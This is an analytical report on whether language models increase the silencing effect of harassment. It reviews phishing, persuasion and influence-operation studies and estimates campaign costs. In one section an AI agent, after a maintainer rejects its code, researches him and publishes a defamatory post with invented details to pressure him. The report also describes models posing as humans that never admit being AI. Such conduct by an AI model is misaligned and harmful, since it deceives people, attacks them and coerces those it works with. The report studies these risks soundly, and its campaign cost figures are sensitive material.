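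A model that always refused would not stop an attacker who could use a different one. Several of the 23 models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are open-weight, so their developers can't see what people do with them. People can write cruel messages without software, but a model could add volume, and personal detail that a human attacker would not have taken the time to find.

### How much personal detail adds

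The largest test of personalized messages used fraud rather than abuse. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent fake phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Some employees got a generic email. For 3,310 others, language models used public web pages to write each person a separate email, for a few cents each.

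About 10.0% of people who got a personalised email clicked the link, compared with 3.9% of those who got a generic one. That comparison exaggerates the effect of personal detail, because most of the generic emails went to employees the researchers had found no public information about. Among employees they had found information about, 6.0% clicked on a generic email written by a model and 4.7% on one written by hand. Personal detail slightly less than doubled the click rate in this group.

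The gain almost disappeared for the people with the most public information:

| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by models | Generic, written by a model | Generic, written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Czybik and colleagues found that models given more material paraphrased it more and kept fewer specific details. People with large public profiles may also be more careful with email. Their click rates for generic emails were only slightly lower than other people's, which suggests that caution explains little of the drop. However, each group that received generic emails had fewer than 100 people.

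If the same pattern held for abuse, personal detail would add least against well-known people, who are also the most frequent targets in the Finnish surveys. There are two reasons to doubt this. The researchers used small models that ran on their own computer, and stronger models may make better use of a long profile. In the same study, a phishing expert with the same web pages and seven minutes per person got 24 of 99 recipients to click, which shows how much the models could improve.

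The other reason is that personal detail works differently in a threat than in a phishing email. A phishing email has to seem plausible as a whole, so one wrong fact can give it away. A threatening message that names a woman's street can frighten her even if everything else in it is wrong, because it shows that someone has looked her up. Penney's survey, in which a personal legal threat silenced more people than a general law did, suggests that such details could matter a great deal, but click rates can't measure how much.

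### Conversations that last for days

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks winning a person's trust before asking for money. They tested whether an AI agent could keep up a false friendship. Twenty-two volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

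The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also trusted the agent more, and most wrote more messages to it than to the human. One volunteer called it "a very good listener". It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but volunteers readily accepted its excuses.

The gap in compliance is less certain than the percentages suggest. Of the 22 participants, ten installed the agent's app and four installed the human partner's. That difference is statistically significant only if all four also installed the agent's app. The apps were also different, since the humans recommended a puzzle game and the agent a productivity tool. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than experienced scammers. The study is good evidence that an agent can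 pass for a friendly person for a week, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional.

The 46% is not an estimate of how many targets an agent could silence. A scammer succeeds if his victim believes he is sincere and does what he asks, whereas a harasser succeeds if he frightens or wears down the target until she stops speaking. The agent won people's trust by being warm and attentive, which a harasser doesn't need to be. It also depended on volunteers who had agreed to keep talking, but the target of abuse can block an account after one message.

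When people do keep talking, replying to them persuades them more than sending a fixed message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a model changed people's political opinions 41% to 52% more than a single message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. A harasser might also have more effect by adapting to what the target says, but the participants in this study had agreed to the conversation and faced no hostility.

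### Many accounts that sound different

Software can make a few attackers look like a crowd only if its accounts don't all sound the same. *HarmProfile* offers indirect evidence on this. Ma and colleagues measured how much each model's harmful text varied in wording, meaning and topic, and found that more capable models tended to produce more varied text (a correlation of 0.55).

A model can vary its wording without varying its ideas much. The researchers tested nine models on a longer list of harms, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano ranked second for variety of wording but second from last for variety of topics. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote more than 5,000 pieces of hateful text, but after about 3,000 it mostly recombined themes it had already used. It could still write about new topics when the researchers supplied them, so the limit was in coming up with them by itself.

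Models from different families also tended to use different kinds of insult, so accounts running on one model might share habits that a careful reader could notice. But people in a real pile-on repeat one another too, so a frightened target may not find the repetition suspicious.

These tests do not show that a model can play 50 characters for a month without mixing them up. Ma and colleagues compared texts but did not ask readers whether the texts seemed to come from different people. Gressel's agent had to maintain only one character with each volunteer. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence that a model can pose as one person than that it can pose as a crowd.

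### More messages and more effect

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that across 18,978 conversations, AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

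The participants had agreed to a conversation, but someone under attack has good reason to stop reading, and information can't persuade people who don't read it. After the first ten long messages, the hundredth may add little for her beyond the work of removing it.

A longer experiment shows that results from a single conversation can be a poor predictor of what happens in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a study that gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One randomly chosen group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

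Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a question with two possible answers, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a persuasive conversation.

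The same mistake would be easy to make about harassment, for example by taking the loss that followed one toxic comment on Wikipedia and multiplying it by a thousand. The persuasion experiment suggests that long exposure can have very little effect if people barely notice it.

Harassment could still be more effective than covert persuasion. The chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up and hide what it was doing, whereas a harasser wants the target to notice and can send messages whenever he likes, at least until filters or blocks stop them. The target can also go quiet without changing her mind. The experiment is a reason not to assume that volume and persistence will work, but it doesn't show that they would fail against someone who is afraid.

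Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that models with superhuman scores in persuasion studies have produced no visible persuasion in the real world. A lack of visible effects would be less reassuring for harassment, because people who have stopped speaking are much harder to count than votes.

### Whether abuse from a machine hurts less

A target who thinks software wrote the insults may find them easier to ignore because they seem less personal. None of these capability tests measured whether people are hurt less, or withdraw less, when they believe software wrote the abuse.

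*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) provides related evidence from polite disagreement. It describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. They seem to have thought that an AI's position was fixed, so there was little point in arguing with it.

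Targets of abuse might react the same way and reply less if they believed there was nobody to convince. That could be a sensible way to save effort, but it could also leave false accusations unanswered in front of onlookers, who may not know that the accuser is a machine. So a target could be less hurt by machine abuse and still say less in public.

The likely effect also depends on how the abuse silences people. A woman who fears violence has fewer possible attackers to worry about if a thousand threats came from one man's software than if they came from a thousand men. Someone who fears being in the minority could also feel better on learning that most of her critics don't exist. But knowing that the messages are automated doesn't reduce the work of reading and reporting them, and it may make that work seem endless, because the software can keep sending more.

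Most targets will not know for certain whether a person or a language model wrote a threat. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models the character their agent had played, and asked each model in several direct ways whether it was an AI. None of the 300 attempts produced an admission. Not knowing could be worse than knowing either way, because a target who wrongly dismisses a threat as automatic could be in danger. She may therefore have to treat every threat as though a person had written it.

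Researchers could safely test part of this by showing volunteers mildly hostile replies to something they had posted, like the comments Reich and Bachl used. They could tell one group that people wrote the replies, tell another that software did, and tell a third nothing about the source. They could then count each group's posts over the following weeks. Because the replies would be identical, any difference between the groups would come from what people believed about the sender.

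## What has been seen in real campaigns

In tests, language models can do many of the tasks in a harassment campaign. In the real campaigns on record, people still did most of the work, and little is known about what happened to most of the targets. For none of the cases below is there independent evidence that abuse written by a model made someone withdraw.

### A smear campaign led by a few accounts

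José Rubén Zamora founded *elPeriódico*, a Guatemalan newspaper known for investigating corruption. The Reuters Institute's *Anatomy of a hate campaign* presents Harald Waxenecker's study of the attacks on Zamora and his family on X, formerly Twitter. Waxenecker found that a few powerful people led the attacks, which portrayed journalism as a crime. The Spanish version, *Anatomía de una campaña de odio*, adds that they designed the strategy.

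Police arrested Zamora in July 2022, and the newspaper closed the following May. The smears may have made the prosecution look more reasonable to the public, but jail silences an editor far more reliably than insults do. IC Magazine's *Social media is being weaponized to criminalize Indigenous leaders and climate activists* describes a similar pattern elsewhere in Guatemala. It summarises an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which interviewed Mayan leaders, some of them in prison or exile. The group argues that online smears prepare the ground for false criminal charges that can carry decades in jail.

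Language models would add little to campaigns like these. The people who run them already have an audience and, in some cases, allies in the justice system, so they don't need thousands of extra messages. An attacker without such allies would gain more from automation but would also be less of a threat to his targets.

### Hundreds of staff and some local models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account of AI in a campaign against critics. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who used the chatbot to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to one of these reports, 300 people in a single province worked on the operations, and other provinces had similar teams. The teams used thousands of accounts, many of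 them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms.

The user also described systematic use of AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, write posts and prepare internal documents. The user said teams in their province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. It found posts online that matched the reports, but the posts did not appear to come from its own models.

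The status reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, and most of those that OpenAI describes needed no AI. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online. Operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law. Others published personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website, and a pro-Taiwan user was sent images of terrorism. Within China, police could simply arrest people, as they did with a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

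Some of these methods were in use before language models were good enough to help much. In August 2023, fake obituaries and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive, spread online. Earlier that year, the US Department of Justice had accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents through fake accounts, breaking into their livestreams and publishing one dissident's personal details.

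AI made some of this work easier. The user mentioned AI-generated screenshots that served as false evidence in complaints to platforms. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that Meta has linked to Chinese law enforcement, used OpenAI's tools to debug code for a website targeting dissidents. This was probably the same website that published the dissidents' personal information.

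Writing messages can't have been enough to keep hundreds of people busy. One unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and *HarmProfile* collected more harmful text than that from language models for a single study. The staff also had to choose targets, replace accounts that platforms had deleted, deal with influencers and work offline. AI agents could take over some of the account work, but not offline tasks such as putting up posters outside somebody's house.

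### What the model refused

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help.

About two weeks later, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without OpenAI's model, so the refusal delayed them by two weeks at most. ChatGPT also edited the user's reports on the harassment of dissidents, perhaps because polishing a report looks like ordinary office work.

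The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. By the user's own count, platforms removed nearly 200 of its accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most popular image on the Japanese art site Pixiv had 108 views. The campaign evidently did not deter Takaichi from speaking about China, since in November, after becoming prime minister, she suggested that Japan could offer military assistance if China attacked Taiwan. But most dissidents don't have a prime minister's police protection or staff to read their messages.

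### What happened to the critics

According to the status reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this, and its account contains no interviews with the targets. The people who wrote the reports wanted to impress their superiors, which is a reason to doubt their claims. But the operation combined online abuse with physical intimidation, and OpenAI warns against taking the claims lightly.

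OpenAI found that the X accounts of three targets, Li Ying (known as Teacher Li), Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan user, were still active on 30 November 2025. This shows only that they hadn't quit X altogether. Any of the three may have been posting less or avoiding certain subjects. OpenAI doesn't name the dissidents who supposedly gave up, so nobody outside the company can check on them.

Hui Bo may have lost part of his audience even though he kept posting. The operators claimed that they had provoked him into arguing with abusive accounts, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. By 29 November, X had placed a restriction notice over his account, and a search for his name showed impostor accounts first. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. If they did, a study that counted his posts might find no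 change even though fewer people could read them.

The operators described a similar attempt to keep dissidents off Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, by registering accounts in their names before they joined. OpenAI found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024. A dissident who joined later would first have to convince readers that his account was the genuine one.

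Researchers could test some of the operators' claims with the methods used to study Wikipedia and German candidates, using other dissidents as the comparison group. But many of the operation's targets have not been publicly named, and if the comparison group included some of them, the study would underestimate the harm.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

A case from February 2026 involved much less human labour. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). Matplotlib is a free charting tool with about 130 million downloads a month. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project required every submission to involve a human who understood the code.

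The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity. The post presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had "learned", including that a contributor's history can be used against them.

Somebody had set the agent up with OpenClaw, free software that lets agents run on a personal computer with little supervision. Shambaugh didn't know who when he wrote his account, but he thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to attack him. The operator later came forward, and Shambaugh wrote another post about it. An operator's word can't settle whether the agent acted on its own, because anyone who had ordered the attack would have reason to deny it. Either way, researching and writing a personal attack no longer took anyone much time.

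The episode did not silence Shambaugh, who published at least four posts about it and wrote that he could "handle a blog post". He worried more about people with something to hide, and about what would happen if a chatbot reviewing his job application for a future employer repeated the accusations.

He was also better placed than most targets. He understood what had attacked him, and the code review was public, so anyone could see that he had followed the project's rules. A local councillor who found a similar post about herself might not know whether a neighbour, a rival or a machine had written it. The attack was two blog posts, far short of a long campaign.

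The attack was meant to get the agent's code accepted rather than to silence the maintainer. A maintainer who gave in would keep posting as usual, and a volunteer might also quietly stop reviewing submissions from agents. Researchers' measures of withdrawal would not capture either response.

### Reaching an audience and reaching a person

Most of the political operations that OpenAI has exposed used language models to influence an audience rather than to silence anyone. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two that the company reported in October. The other two in the table come from the February report.

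| Operation | What the model did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Wrote comments and news articles, translated others | Users in several countries, one connected to a for-hire actor, coordinated the posting | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets |
| Posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network | Wrote posts in several languages and batches of comments in English | Ran popular channels and drew up plans for campaigns in Africa | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
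| Russian campaign in Latin America | Made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Local employees did genuine research, apparently unaware of the Russian link | Some false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials |
| Iranian fake journalists | Improved articles, wrote pitches to editors and batches of comments | Placed nearly 100 articles under seven false names | Some outlets had large audiences; comments drew few likes, views or replies |

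OpenAI concluded that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In both, people used AI to make parts of the work easier. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the efforts to place stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

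The Rybar posts are the best evidence that good text alone doesn't bring an audience. A single prompt produced seven tweets, and six X accounts each posted one. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI therefore thinks an account's follower count mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

Mass-produced abuse can succeed without the thousands of readers an influence operation needs, because a threat only has to be read by its target. Even a reply from an account with no followers can appear in the target's notifications. Neither Antoniuk's article nor OpenAI's February report gives, for any target, the share of abusive messages that got through.

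View counts are some evidence of a campaign's effect on onlookers. The unit that made more than 50,000 posts reported that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. People can't be intimidated by posts they never see, and the spiral of silence can't start if nobody notices which opinions appear to be winning. Campaigns with so little reach would silence few onlookers, even if the same messages were wearing down the target.

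Some operations publicly attacked particular people or publications. OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024) describes fake accounts that posted model-written English comments on X. The comments mostly criticised members of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which was started by the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Argentine operation targeted the local edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called the alleged cult leader an "extravagant guru". Its accounts accused the magazine of bad journalism in comments under unrelated posts about music, and one reader replied "eh????" to a complaint under a post about a singer.

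One of the Argentine operation's users received instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. At that rate, fifty accounts targeting one reporter would send her 1,000 messages a day, which a model could write very cheaply. The magazine comments show that operators are willing to use models for such attacks, but not that the attacks would make a reporter give up her subject.

Operators are also automating some of the work of running accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Their personas encouraged an influencer who criticised the United States. This shows that operators see value in making one speaker feel that a crowd is watching, though in this case they did it to encourage the speaker rather than to harass them.

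A news site called The Wire by Acutus went further and contacted people directly. According to Tom's Hardware, an automated system drafted and reviewed the site's stories, while bots with fake bylines asked real people for quotes. The site had published 94 articles since late December 2025, and an AI detector classified 69% of them as entirely machine-written. Model Republic investigated the site and concluded that Michael Chen, the reporter named as the sender of one email, almost certainly didn't exist. The emails asked for written interviews and threatened nobody. Still, the system approached people one at a time, under a false identity, with questions meant for them, and a harasser's software would need to do much the same.

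### Which cases come to light

AI companies can see only how people use their own models. OpenAI learned about the Chinese operation because someone used ChatGPT to edit its paperwork, while the operators apparently relied on other models for the posts. The Russian operators likewise used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR. The record therefore over-represents large organisations, where people have superiors to report to. A man harassing his former partner has no such reports to write, and if he uses an open-weight model on his own computer, no AI company can see what he is doing.

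A company can miss harassment even on its own service if the requests look like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that a meaningful share of the threat activity the company finds falls into a "gray zone", where the same request, such as one to translate a text, could be innocent or abusive. A request for a summary of a councillor's public statements could also fall there, since a journalist and a stalker might word it the same way.

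Investigators also find public posts more easily than private messages. OpenAI connected many of these operations to real accounts by searching the internet for matching text or hashtags. It can't do that with a threat sent by email or a phone call in a cloned voice, so the published cases are weak evidence of how common such threats are. In the UN Women survey, however, about a quarter of the women who answered the question believed that some of the abuse they had received involved AI.

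DFRLab, a group that investigates online campaigns, reported in December 2024 that a pro-government campaign in Kenya had used AI tools to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections. A marketing firm that employs influencers appeared to be involved. A month earlier, DFRLab had described a smear campaign by pro-Hezbollah accounts against Lebanese journalists. Independent investigations like these cover operations that OpenAI can't see, but researchers choose them one at a time, so they can't show how often such campaigns happen. OpenAI's reports, which began in 2024, have the same weakness because the company decides which operations to publish.

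News coverage probably favours the most unusual cases, such as an agent that attacks a programmer on its own, over presumably far more common ones, such as a man who uses a chatbot to rewrite his insults. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that its models added little to an operation. Its evidence of low view counts supports that conclusion as far as audiences are concerned, but it has much less evidence about the effect on the people attacked.

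The targets who tell their stories are not typical either. Media Defence's *Troll Farms and Threats* is about a journalist, S, whom organised trolls attacked online. Police told her a case against her would disappear if she apologised to the people who had complained. She apologised in a room full of men who were making sexual threats. She later became an award-winning journalist and began writing a book about the troll farms. If she had left journalism after that meeting, there might have been no article about her.

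This kind of selection can hide nearly all the harm. Suppose a campaign silences 20 of its 100 targets. If one in ten of those who carry on later publishes an account, but only one in a hundred of those who fall silent does, there would be 40 accounts by people who carried on for every one by someone who fell silent. A reader who relied on published accounts would conclude that harassment almost never silences anyone.

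## An estimate of how many more people automation could silence

Nobody has counted the people whom automated abuse has silenced. Any estimate therefore has to multiply several smaller quantities, and researchers have measured only some of them. For people attacked directly, the calculation is:

Silenced days = *N* × *r* × *w* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of extra people attackers target because software makes it easier, *r* is the share of them the abuse reaches, *w* is the added chance that someone it reaches will withdraw, and *d* is the number of days of speech lost by each person who withdraws. The same product for onlookers, with *r* as the share who notice the campaign, gives a second figure to add to the first.

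A silenced day is one on which a person would have spoken in public but did not. Two days at half her usual output count as one silenced day. Leaving out *d* gives the number of people silenced.

The share of targets reached can be much higher than the share of messages delivered. If an attacker sends a target 1,000 messages and filters stop 99% of them, ten still reach her. Her chance of withdrawing presumably depends on how many messages she sees, but nobody has measured how.

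### 100,000 extra insults on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia study provides most of the formula's inputs. Smirnov and colleagues found that people who received a toxic comment on English Wikipedia lost an average of 1.2 more active days over the next 100 days than similar editors did. Suppose someone sent one extra toxic comment to each of 100,000 editors, most of the roughly 120,000 who are active there. The average already includes any recipients who never read the comment, so *r* is 1. If the comments cause the whole loss, the editors would lose about 120,000 active days in total over the next 100 days.

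The published significance level implies a margin of error of only about 14,000 days either way. Uncertainty about whether the comments themselves caused the loss matters far more. If half of the measured loss came from the disputes behind the comments, the total would be 60,000 days. An unprompted automated insult would have no dispute behind it, so the lower figure may be closer to the true effect.

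The number of people silenced is even less certain than the number of days, because the same number of days could come from a few people leaving or many people taking short breaks.

### The cost of a campaign by hand and by machine

How many more people attackers target depends partly on what it costs to attack each one. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used press reports about Russian operations to estimate the cost of writing a short post by hand. The operations paid writers $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected five to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, averaging 44 cents. At that average, writing 1,000 messages to one target would cost $440.

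Models now write the same amount for almost nothing. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and Musser assumes 40 tokens for a short post. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the open-weight V4-Flash at $0.22 per million tokens read and $0.66 per million written, outside peak hours. If the model also reads 1,000 tokens of background before writing each message, 1,000 messages would cost 25 cents at those prices. At the prices OpenAI lists for its GPT-6 models, they would cost between 12 cents and $12, if the models didn't refuse to write them.

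Tailoring messages to each target adds little time or expense. *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Hazell, 2023) describes using GPT-3.5, now long outdated, to write a personalised email to each of more than 600 British members of parliament. Each email took about 14 seconds and cost a fraction of a cent, so the whole set would have taken less than three hours.

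Accounts are harder to produce than text. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the phone verification needed for a fake account on X or Instagram cost an average of 10 cents in the year to July 2025. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and more than 90% of the time with another. At 10 cents an attempt and a 21% success rate, 50 working accounts would cost about $24, though they would have no history or followers.

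In Musser's model, a person also has to check each draft before it goes out. If checking is *α* times as fast as writing and a share *p* of the drafts is usable, each usable message costs 1/(*α* × *p*) as much in labour as one written by hand. Someone who checks four times as fast as she writes breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Musser found that even a very reliable language model would save at most about 70%, because people must still be paid to check the drafts.

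Harassers may not bother to check what the model writes. Musser notes that full automation could work for campaigns meant only to distract people, since the quality of each post hardly matters. Much the same is true of abuse, because even a clumsy insult is abusive. Someone would still have to choose the target and deal with problems. If that took 15 minutes a day for 20 days, the labor would cost about $27 at the middle of Musser's wage range.

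| Cost of sending one target 1,000 messages | Written by hand | Written by a model, every message checked | Written by a model, lightly supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking | $440 | $132 | $0.25 |
| 50 accounts | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| Five hours of management | $27 | $27 | $27 |
| Total | $491 | $183 | $51 |

The wages and prices in the table come from published sources, but the number of accounts and the hours of management are guesses. The cost of writing falls by more than 99.9%, while the total cost falls by only about 90%. Accounts and management make up nearly all of the remaining cost, so cheaper models would save an attacker almost nothing more.

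If platforms removed all 50 accounts every day, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts over the 20 days, which would cost about $476. The total would then be about $943 by hand and $503 by machine, so automation would save less than half. Musser also warns that accounts and distribution can cost some operations more than the text does.

Crude abuse was cheap before language models became common. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in which 200 fake comments cost about €10, or €50 per 1,000, which is close to the cost of the lightly supervised campaign in the table. Automation therefore saves little on interchangeable insults posted by crowds of accounts, and most on messages that mention the target's own life or answer what she has just written, which used to need a person's attention.

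Real operations run by hand can cost more than Musser's average. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes a Russia-linked network in Moldova that had recruited around 200 people by August 2025. They received 600 to 3,000 lei a month, according to Ziarul de Gardă, a Moldovan newspaper that infiltrated the network. Radio Moldova puts the top of that range at $170. DFRLab collected 12,655 posts from July to September, so if all 200 recruits were paid for all three months, each post cost between $1.60 and $8. The true cost is probably lower, since some recruits did nothing and DFRLab is unlikely to have found every post. But the organisers also had to train recruits, call them every night at 8 p.m. and check their links before paying them. A language model needs none of this, so automation saves more than the cost of writing the posts suggests.

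AI agents may also reduce the need for managers. Citing US officials and security researchers, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents opened fake accounts and coordinated posts with little human involvement, though the campaigns were crude. If agents could do all the management in the example, the cost per target would fall from $51 to about $24, nearly all of it for accounts.

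Many harassers are unpaid, so a model would save them time instead of money. At 15 messages an hour, a man who harasses his former partner would need 67 hours to write 1,000 messages by hand. With a model, he could send the same number with only five hours of management. But he has only one target, so the time saved might lead him to harass her more without adding anyone to *N*.

### Low, middle and high scenarios

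Imagine a country with 100,000 people who speak in public as part of their work, such as journalists, local politicians and academics. Going by the Finnish surveys, about half of them might face harassment in a year, and a fifth of those 50,000 might censor themselves, so 10,000 people would already be holding back. The scenarios below estimate how many more people automation would silence in a year by adding new targets.

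| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people targeted | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | Guess |
| Share of them reached | 30% | 60% | 90% | Guess |
| Added chance that a reached target withdraws | 4% | 10% | 20% | Low and high from studies, middle a guess |
| Days lost per target who withdraws | 5 | 30 | 100 | Guess |
| Onlookers per target | 100 | 100 | 100 | Guess |
| Share of onlookers who notice | 10% | 20% | 50% | Guess |
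| Added chance that they withdraw | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | Low and high from experiments, middle a guess |
| Days lost per onlooker who withdraws | 1 | 2 | 10 | Guess |
| **Targets silenced** | 12 | 300 | 3,600 | |
| **Onlookers silenced** | 0 | 500 | 20,000 | |
| **Silenced days** | 60 | 10,000 | 560,000 | |

The 5,000 new targets in the middle scenario are roughly what the fall in costs would produce. Suppose paid campaigns account for 1% of present targets, or 500 people, and their organisers spend everything they save on attacking more people. If costs fell by about 90%, they could attack nearly ten times as many people, adding a little over 4,000 new targets. The 1% is a guess. The number of new targets would reach 20,000 only if unpaid harassers also attacked many more people.

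The added chance of withdrawal has better support. The low value of 4% is the gap in withdrawal between newcomers to ordinary subreddits who received a neutral reply and those who received an attack. The high value of 20% is the share of harassed Finnish professionals who censor themselves, and it assumes that none of them would have done so without the harassment. For onlookers, the low value comes from the experiments that found no loss of participation. The high value is the fall of two percentage points that Morales and Samahita measured after a warning about public backlash, though that fall could have been due to chance.

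The expected loss per person reached, which is the chance of withdrawal multiplied by the days lost, is 0.2 days in the low scenario, 3 in the middle and 20 in the high. As a rough check, one toxic comment on English Wikipedia was associated with a loss of 1.2 active days. A campaign ought to do more damage than a single comment, so the middle value is plausible and the low one looks too small.

In the middle scenario, automation adds 300 silenced targets to the 10,000 people already censoring themselves, an increase of 3%. The high scenario adds 36%, and the low one about 0.1%. Each extreme requires every input to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely, so the middle scenario is the most believable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

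The next table changes one input at a time, keeping the others at their middle values, to show where better evidence would help most. With every input at its middle value, the estimate is 10,000 silenced days.

| Input changed | Silenced days at its low value | Silenced days at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| New people targeted | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Days lost per target who withdraws | 2,500 | 31,000 |
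| Added chance that a target withdraws | 4,600 | 19,000 |
| Share of targets reached | 5,500 | 14,500 |
| Days lost per onlooker who withdraws | 9,500 | 14,000 |
| Added chance that an onlooker withdraws | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Share of onlookers who notice | 9,500 | 11,500 |

The estimate depends most on the number of new targets, then on how long they stay quiet, and both figures are guesses. Researchers have mostly studied how likely harassed people are to withdraw, which affects the result less because they have already narrowed the range. Following a few hundred harassed people for a year would improve the estimate more than another survey on whether they censor themselves.

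None of the three onlooker inputs has much effect alone, but if all three took their high values while every other input stayed at its middle value, the total would be 59,000 days, more than changing any one input produces. The three could well rise together, since a frightening campaign against someone well known would attract more notice and deter more of the people who noticed it.

### People who already get all the abuse they can notice

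The scenarios count only new targets, which assumes that more abuse would not affect people who already receive a lot of it. This may be true of the most prominent people. A television presenter who receives 2,000 hostile replies a day and reads 50 of them will still read 50 if the number doubles. Staff may screen her messages, and she has probably already decided whether the job is worth the abuse.

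The other people under attack are less likely to have reached the point where more abuse has no further effect. If automation raised the chance of withdrawal by one percentage point among all 50,000 present targets, then with the middle values for reach and duration, another 300 people would fall silent and lose a total of 9,000 days. That is as much as all the new targets in the middle scenario. The estimate depends heavily on whether present targets have reached that point, which no study has tested. A better-informed threat could also affect someone who has stopped noticing insults, because even a presenter who gets 2,000 hostile replies a day would notice one that named her daughter's school.

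Most of the additional people silenced would probably be people who attract little abuse now. A paid attacker has reason to target someone only if silencing her is worth more to him than the campaign costs. He might choose a newspaper editor if a campaign costs $491, but at $51 he could also afford to attack a school board member, a scientist who has given two interviews or a resident who objects to a building project. These people rarely have staff or a security adviser, and they may never have received a threat before. The Wikipedia records also suggest that newcomers are the easiest to drive away.

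Their silence would be hard to notice. When a columnist leaves, readers ask why, but few people would remark on a planning meeting with two objectors instead of five. Losing one of the few people who understand a subject can also remove more from public debate than losing one of a hundred commentators on national politics.

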